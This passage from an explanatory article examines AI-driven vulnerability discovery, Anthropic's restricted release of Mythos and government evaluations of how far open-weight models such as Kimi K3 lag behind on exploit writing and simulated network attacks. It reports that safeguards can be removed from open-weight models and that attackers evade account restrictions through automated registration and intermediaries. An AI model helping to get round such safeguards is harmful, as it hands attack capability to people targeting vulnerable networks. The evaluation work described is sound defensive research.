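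Vlcek's conclusion suits AISLE commercially, since the company sells a system for finding what other tools miss, and the article ends by offering readers a code audit. It also seems to conflict with Fort's claim in April that the ability to discover flaws was already "broadly accessible". Both can be right if Fort means ordinary flaws and Vlcek means rare ones.

The prices are weak evidence about AI. They rose by about 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2019 and by 16 to 20 percent a year after that, depending on the current figure used. The growth rate hardly changed on Vlcek's numbers, and three dates are too few to show what happened once AI began finding real flaws in 2025. Prices can also rise because there are more buyers or because phones have become harder to break into. A buyer of a phone exploit pays for several flaws combined into a reliable attack, so the price is a poor guide to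 the cost of finding one flaw in a library.

Even if Vlcek is right about the most expensive exploits, most attackers don't need them. He points out that some of the most damaging flaws of the past decade were technically unremarkable mistakes in widely used business software. If such mistakes became cheaper to find, the result could be a great deal of harm, even while the price of a phone exploit kept rising.

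### How long a restricted release helps

Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies and open-source developers because it thought attackers might otherwise benefit more in the short term. It still thinks defenders will benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, other developers will probably build models that are as good at writing exploits, whether or not they intend to.

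The size of defenders' lead over attackers depends largely on how capable open-weight models are, because anyone can download and run them. Their developers can't withdraw them or cut off a user, and users can often remove the safeguards. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models. The better one, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with an open-weight DeepSeek model that didn't get as far.

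Four to seven months after the announcement of Mythos would be between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of projection because Mythos was an unusually large jump. In late May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos's level to be widely available in six to twelve months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027.

The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model whose developer planned to release it for download in late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not exploit any of the 41 flaws in *ExploitBench* to run its own code, while the best models did so with about 20. This suggests that Mythos's lead over open models in writing exploits lasted longer than the roughly four months between its release and Kimi K3's.

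Kimi K3 did better at attacking the simulated corporate network on which AISI had tested Mythos. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6, which puts it roughly five months behind on that test. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. An attacker with such a model and initial access to a small, poorly defended network could probably break further into it, even without being able to write the hardest exploits.

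Some attackers may not have to wait for open models. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed the same simulated attack in tests with their safeguards off. The public versions have safeguards, but Google has seen attackers register accounts automatically and use intermediaries to get anonymous access to the best commercial models. Restrictions probably slow an amateur more than a well-funded group that can keep replacing blocked accounts.

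A restricted release therefore gives defenders a longer head start in writing exploits than in finding flaws. AISLE found its OpenSSL flaws before Mythos existed, so restricting Mythos could not have stopped an attacker with a similar system from finding them too. Anthropic's partners did get months to search with a model that few attackers could use. Large firms appear to have used that time well, but many open-source maintainers could not keep up with the reports.
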